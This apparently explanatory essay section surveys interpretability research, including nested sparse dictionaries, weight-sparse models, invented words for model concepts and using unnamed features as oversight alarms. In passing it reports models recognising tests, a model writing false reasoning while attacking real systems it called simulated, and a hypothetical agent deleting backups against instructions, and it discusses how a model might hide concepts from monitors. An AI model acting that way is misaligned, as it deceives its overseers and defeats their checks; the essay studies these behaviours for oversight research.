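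Real audits do miss things. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's evidence about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and concluded that there might be more. METR was also concerned that the model could tell when it was being tested, so suppressing this awareness in Sonnet 4.5 evidently hadn't solved the problem for later models. An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expressed uncertainty about whether current assessment methods alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

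Incomplete reading may still be good enough for many purposes. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 podcast interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggested that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help considerably alongside other safeguards. Multiplying the two gives an 81% chance of noticing any one concept at a given moment. If a harmful plan involved five concepts, each with an independent 81% chance of detection, a monitor would miss all five about once in 4,000 times.

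Assuming independence probably overstates the monitor's reliability. Dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, so a plan that involved several of them could go undetected much more often. The risk would be even higher with a model that had learned to avoid the monitor, because it might hide all five concepts at once.

### Can researchers leave less to read?

An ordinary dictionary has no particular order, so a reader may come across a feature for one street in San Francisco before any feature for cities. One remedy is to train several dictionaries inside one another, as Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did with what they called Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, after the Russian dolls. The first entries form a small dictionary, which is part of a larger one, and so on. Each has to rebuild the activation using only its own entries:

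$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

Here *m* takes a few values, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the activation rebuilt from the first *m* entries. The smallest dictionary has to work without the others, so its entries need to cover broad and common concepts, while later entries can add detail.

This should also reduce absorption, which left the feature for words starting with S inactive on "short". The smallest of the nested dictionaries may have no entry for "short", so the broader entry has to stay active. Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction.

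If dictionaries were arranged this way, researchers could save a lot of reading. Suppose 12,000 broad entries each split into ten narrower ones, and those split twice more in the same way, giving 12 million entries at the finest level. At a minute each, someone could read all the broad entries in 200 hours, then follow any of them down to the finest level by reading 30 more. But the nested method doesn't show which narrow entries belong under which broad ones, so researchers have to work that out. A reader would also have to choose the right branches, and few would have thought to check the herb features to find out why a model recommended chocolate for soup.

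Nested dictionaries leave the model unchanged. A more radical approach is to train models with few connections between their parts. If 4,000 neurons each connect to all 4,000 neurons in the next layer, there are 16 million connections, but if each connects to only 16, there are 64,000. Researchers can limit the connections by keeping most of the model's weights at zero throughout training.

Gao and other researchers at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They gave small models simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a piece of quoted text in code. They then deleted as much of each model as they could without harming its performance on the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Many were simple enough for a person to follow from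 beginning to end.

These models need an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers also had difficulty keeping them readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, while frontier models have many billions. By comparison, running GPT-4 through its dictionary lowered its performance only as much as a tenfold cut in computing power would.

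Developers are unlikely to accept such a drawback in a product that competes with ordinary models. Sparse models could still be useful in research, because a readable mechanism in a small sparse model may suggest what to look for in a large one. Barez and colleagues think it is still unclear whether models designed to be readable can lead to complete understanding.

### Should researchers still aim for complete understanding?

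Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to read. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses problems that matter directly for developing advanced AI safely, and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which can be scored today and resemble problems researchers expect to face later. For example, finding a planted goal in a model is a proxy for finding a goal that arose by accident.

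Google DeepMind recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and trying something more complicated only if these fail. The main argument for this is that researchers regularly find out whether their work is useful. A team could spend years improving dictionaries without learning whether they help anyone find a dangerous model. Sheshadri and colleagues' results support this concern, since dictionary features helped little in their tests, while having the model continue raw text helped a great deal.

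Nanda has also come to doubt that researchers can fully understand a model. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that the idea of full understanding "hasn't really panned out", which he blamed on models being complex and messy. He saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the strong guarantees that some people want.

Anthropic's leaders have been more optimistic. In 2025, Amodei estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, but said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems reliably by 2027, which falls short of complete understanding but is much broader than answering one question at a time.

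Supporters of ambitious interpretability want to go further. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they argue that only a full account of a model can rule out hidden dangers, because a search for known problems can always miss one that nobody thought to look for. They also think researchers can measure progress along the way, starting with fairly loose tests of whether an explanation is correct and making the tests stricter as methods improve.

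A critical essay, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that proxy tasks reward the wrong kind of work. If researchers compare every method with simple prompting, the surviving methods will be those that score well on today's tasks, whether or not they help anyone understand models. For example, researchers who judged dictionaries only by the results with planted behaviours would probably abandon them, even if better dictionaries would later detect things that prompting can't.

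A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that a plan that had to show its usefulness within ten years might have excluded Newton and Darwin, who couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before working them out. This is a fair warning against making every project pass an immediate practical test. But people easily remember the open-ended research that succeeded and forget the much larger amount that led nowhere. The argument is also little help in deciding when a project has failed.

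The pragmatic approach assumes that most of a model doesn't matter for any particular safety question, and that researchers can find the part that does. The approach worked well for studying Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested, where researchers knew what they were looking for, but it would work badly for a danger that none of their questions covered.

The ambitious approach depends on researchers being able to automate the reading or shorten it. The sparse models provide some evidence that the reading can be shortened, but only for simple tasks in very small models. If most interactions in a large model are exceptions rather than general patterns, a complete explanation would be nearly as hard to use as the model itself.

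Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits and said that Anthropic was working on ways to find them automatically. At that scale, machines would have to do most of the reading even if the ambitious approach succeeded. Barez and colleagues rate that approach as highly robust to deception, but rate automated interpretability as poorly robust. A full account of a frontier model would therefore have to rely on the less robust approach, unless people found a way to check the machines' work without repeating it.

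## What should researchers do if alien concepts are the obstacle?

Reading features faster helps when people can understand them but there are too few readers. If people lack the concept a feature represents, adding readers won't help, because they will lack it too. A labelling model that ran ten times as fast would still describe unfamiliar concepts in the closest familiar words.

A complete map wouldn't necessarily help either. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) points out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone hasn't given them a meaningful understanding of it. The worm has only about 300 neurons, so the obstacle isn't a lack of time to read the map.

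Researchers could instead invent words for a model's concepts or have the model teach them to people. Both approaches can work only for concepts that people can learn. If a concept is alien in the strict sense, researchers would have to work with it untranslated.

### Adding a word to a frozen model

Hewitt and colleagues treat reading a model as a communication problem between two parties with different concepts. People coin words, such as "doomscrolling", for complicated things they often need to refer to, and the researchers propose doing the same with models.

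Their method has three steps. They first add a new token to the model's vocabulary, with its own embedding, which is the list of numbers the model receives in place of a word. They then put the new word into otherwise ordinary prompts. Finally, they train the embedding so that those prompts make a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely:

$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,\, y_c,\, y_r)\big]$$

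Here *x* is a prompt containing the new word, $y_c$ is the preferred answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is lower the more strongly the model favours $y_c$. Training changes only the word's embedding, $E_w$, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked a Gemma model for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Its answers to the test questions never met these limits when the request was in plain English, but met them much more often once the researchers replaced "ensure" in the request with the new word.

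The second experiment used a new word to make Gemma's answers more varied. A stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote a series of different answers to each question, and the researchers trained the new word so that it made each answer more likely relative to the one before it. They then had Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number 69% of the time within 10 guesses and more than 99% of the time within 40. Without the new word, Gemma guessed 5 and 7 far more often than other numbers, so even 100 guesses found the secret number only about 20% of the time. With the new word, its guesses were much more varied and its chances greatly improved.

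But these experiments taught the model human concepts, length and variety. To read a model, researchers need to learn its own concepts. Hewitt and colleagues tried this by creating a word for Gemma's idea of a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained it to associate the word with the highest-scoring answers. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely *not*" good ones.

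Gemma refused a request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good", as if the recipe might be dangerous. Gemma often scored refusals lowest, so the trained word "good" had captured something about its preferences. The word also worked when negated, although the training never included that negation. But anyone could have learned the same thing by reading the lowest-scoring answers.

### Can a model explain its new words?

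A model that can use a new word may also be able to describe what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small model, Gemma-3-4B, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked the model for synonyms and gave it a twelve-item questionnaire, and a stronger model condensed its questionnaire answers into one description.

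To check the descriptions, the researchers used what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in a prompt with the description and measured whether the model behaved in the same way. In this table, 0% is the model's default behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples:

| What the word stood for | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
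| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves, even though the model had never seen the words defined. But the descriptions may not come entirely from the model's knowledge of the words. A word that produces flattery can also make the questionnaire answers flattering, and the stronger model can then describe the flattery it sees. The researchers suspect that something similar happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

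Some of the synonyms were odd, such as "lack", which Gemma offered for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means brevity to these models but not to people. This is a small, real example of a model using a familiar word in an unfamiliar way, though people can learn this use quickly.

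Other synonyms seem to come from the word's starting point. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The embedding for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that handle images. When researchers simply asked such a model to describe its learned tokens, it usually treated each one as the nearest ordinary token, which tended to be its starting point.

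### Does naming a concept mean understanding it?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it. For example, a person who can't read a menu can order dish number 37 and get the same meal every time without knowing what is in it.

Even the model may not be able to do much with a new word besides follow requests that use it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether models could tell which answers showed the behaviour a new word stood for, and which of two answers showed more of it. Words trained only through requests like "Give me a ⟨new word⟩ answer" failed these tests in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training method. Nearly all passed when trained on direct questions about the behaviour.

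A model could pass and still fail to explain the word. In another part of the study, three larger models learned a word for reckless advice about extreme sports and could recognise and compare examples of it with at least 93% accuracy. Africa and Holmes then asked each model 90 times for a one-word meaning or synonym. Qwen most often answered "imbalance", though it sometimes gave "risky" or "careless". Gemma most often answered "understand" and "lied". OLMo, whose training started from the word "thing", most often answered "entity" and "object".

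A model may respond to a word without recognising what it refers to, or recognise what it refers to without being able to explain it. None of the tests measured whether a person had learned anything. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which trains new words to improve a frozen model at particular skills, didn't measure this either. People could find such words very useful without knowing how they work.

A name is still useful because it lets researchers collect cases, compare notes and combine the concept with others. If they label a feature "sentiment", they will tend to assume that it matches the human idea, whereas an invented name can remind them to check. The first paper concedes that ordinary language might be able to describe any machine concept, though at great length. In that case, a new word mainly saves space, much as "mammal" replaces a long list of species.

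In the follow-up, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. No English word describes such answers, so this is the nearest thing to a word for a concept that people lack. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the new word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. The word also combined fairly well with words for "short" and "containing numbers". But the researchers didn't report that anyone had learned what makes Gemini assign an answer a high probability.

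The evidence therefore supports using new words to control models, but the idea that they help people understand unfamiliar concepts is still mostly a proposal. A fair test would give two groups of people the same examples of a machine concept and let only one group experiment with a word for it. If that group were no better than the other at recognising new cases, the word would not have helped them understand the concept, even if it controlled the model well.

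### Can the model teach people?

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models teach people the concepts the models use. In agentic interpretability, a person gradually learns how a model works through a long conversation with it. Like a good teacher, the model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and uses this to choose what to explain next.

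Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a language model with AlphaZero's knowledge of chess teaches a strong player a concept called "super_chess_37". The model finds that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, so it designs puzzles to fill that gap and answers questions. The best existing evidence is that four grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's solutions, but they did not converse with the program.

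The natural way to test such teaching is to ask students to predict how the concept applies to new cases. Suppose researchers choose 40 new texts, half of which activate a feature, and ask a student to say which ones. Someone guessing would get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time. The students should also do better than people who have seen the same examples without a lesson, since the examples alone might be enough to work out the pattern.

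Kim and colleagues expect evaluation to be difficult, because every student is different and the student's replies change the lesson. They suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for people. This would make testing cheaper but is risky here, because another model might already have the concept or be able to learn something that people can't.

A more basic objection is that the model may teach a convenient story instead of the real concept. If the two agree on 95% of cases, a student who learned only the story would get about 38 out of 40 right and seem to have learned the concept. About 13% of the time, a random set of 40 texts wouldn't include any case where the two disagree. Researchers therefore need to look for texts on which the story gives the wrong answer, and they shouldn't let the model choose the test.

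Even a perfect score would show only that the explanation predicts when the feature is active. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that match a model's outputs from those that also match the steps inside it. To check the steps, researchers must compare the explanation with the model's activations, or change something inside the model and see whether the explanation predicts the result.

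A model can give a convenient but false account of its reasoning without deliberately lying. In its arithmetic, Haiku invented an intermediate result that made its written reasoning look sound. Pierucci and colleagues describe a more serious case from 2026. Anthropic had told its models that they were in simulated cybersecurity exercises, but a mistake in the setup let them reach real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making it clear that the systems were real didn't reliably stop the attacks, as it should have if that belief explained them. Anthropic then warned against relying only on Claude's written reasoning to infer what it believed.

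Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be the wrong tool for a model that successfully deceives people, and they recommend inspecting the model directly for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while switching parts of it on and off, as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with changes it didn't choose. This might expose some lies, but a model that is mistaken about itself but not lying could also give consistent answers.

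The teaching would have failed if students did no better than people who had learned a plausible but false explanation, or if they failed whenever the model's explanation didn't match its activations. These tests are worth trying now on familiar concepts, where researchers already know the right answer.

### Working without a translation

Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers can study a representation before they know what it means, and perhaps without ever knowing. They treat interpreting a representation, or saying what it represents in human terms, as a separate task from identifying it. To identify it, researchers only need to be able to find it and measure its effects, and they can label it with a code number.

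The work starts with a pattern that recurs in the model's activations. Researchers establish which inputs activate it and whether it persists across different prompts and datasets. They then change it and measure what happens later. If $Z$ is the strength of the pattern and $Y$ is some measurable outcome, the pattern has an effect when

$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z + \delta)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = z))$$

The word *do* means that researchers set the strength themselves rather than waiting for it to vary. This matters because Menon and colleagues found dictionary features that varied with understandable properties of the input but had little effect on what the model did, as Pierucci and colleagues note.

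Almost any large change to a model's activations will affect its output, so researchers also need controls. They can make changes of the same size in random directions and check whether the model still writes fluently. They should also test the effect on new data, because searching through millions of patterns and many possible outcomes is bound to turn up some striking coincidences.

They ask what the pattern means only after that. It becomes a candidate for an alien concept if it is stable and has specific effects, but attempts to label it give weak or inconsistent results. It is still only a candidate, because it could be a fragment of a split feature, or someone may later find another ordinary explanation.

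Researchers already use the individual steps on features they can name, such as those for refusal. Some features of protein models are also useful for prediction, although nobody can explain them yet. But the search for alien concepts in language models is still a proposal. It would fail if the candidates disappeared on new data or had no more effect than random directions. If the candidates all turned out to have ordinary meanings, the method would have worked, and the alien-concept problem would look less serious.

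### Explanations that only machines check

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, want computers to find and check explanations of a model's behaviour, which people could then use without understanding them.

A mathematical proof would be the safest kind of explanation, but proving much about a large network seems infeasible. Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed heuristic arguments as an alternative in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). These arguments are less certain than proofs and can be revised. They treat things as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

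For example, suppose a model does something harmful only when two internal conditions both hold, and each holds in one run in 1,000. If they are unrelated, the harm should occur in one run in a million. If an argument shows that the second condition holds in half the runs where the first does, the estimate rises to one in 2,000. A computer can check the calculation without anyone knowing what either condition represents.

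The researchers hope to use such explanations to notice when a model does a familiar thing for an unfamiliar reason. If an explanation accounts for a model's reassuring reports during training, a program could check whether it also accounts for a new report, and raise an alarm if it doesn't. People would have to understand what the alarm means, but not the explanation.

Most of this is still theory. In 2024, Wu and Hilton, two of the Center's researchers, compared ways of estimating how often small language models would produce very rare outputs. Methods based on the models' activations did better than sampling outputs, but searching for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still. The larger programme would fail if the explanations were as hard to find as proofs, or if they predicted rare harms no better than ordinary testing. Unusual reasons can also be harmless, so an alarm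 that went off for all of them would be of little use.

### What could an overseer do with an unnamed feature?

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its servers, and in one run in 10,000 the agent deletes backups that it has instructions to keep. Researchers find that a certain feature, number 7041, is usually active shortly before a deletion. Nobody can see what the texts that activate it have in common, and the labelling model gives a different answer each time. These are invented results for a million runs:

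| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Backups deleted | 90 | 10 |
| No deletion | 1,000 | 998,900 |

An overseer could use the feature as an alarm without knowing what it means. Stopping the agent whenever the feature is active would prevent 90 of the 100 deletions. Only about one in 12 of the 1,090 alarms would be genuine, but checking them all, at five minutes each, would take about 91 hours. Checking every run would take more than 83,000 hours.

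The overseer could also find out whether the feature helps cause the deletions. Researchers could replay the recorded runs from just before a deletion with the feature suppressed. Suppose that suppressing random directions by the same amount still leaves deletions in 80% of replays. The researchers want to compare two possibilities, that suppressing the feature does no more than this or that it lowers the rate to 20%. If they try five replays and see one deletion, the ratio of the two probabilities is

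$$\frac{5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4}{5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^4} = 64$$

The result is 64 times as likely if the feature matters as if it doesn't. Pierucci and colleagues recommend a fuller version of this comparison that averages over a range of possible rates. If the effect held up, the company could check that suppressing the feature didn't make the agent worse at its job, then suppress it in everyday use.

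But the overseer's only reason to trust the alarm would be its record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such predictions to those of an oracle, which people can trust only because it has been right before. The record covers one version of the agent, with certain tools and tasks. If the company gave the agent a new tool, nobody would know whether the feature would still precede deletions. Nobody would know what was different about the ten deletions it missed either, or whether some of the 1,000 apparently false alarms signaled a different kind of harm.

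Training the agent to keep the feature inactive would be risky for the same reason. The deletions might stop, or the agent might learn to delete backups without activating the feature, and the company could then no longer use the feature to detect deletions.

The overseer also wouldn't know what else to look for, because the numbers in the table could be the same whether the feature meant "the disk is nearly full" or "nobody will check this". If it meant the disk was nearly full, the company could buy more storage, but if it meant nobody would check, the overseer should also look for faked test results and unreported errors.
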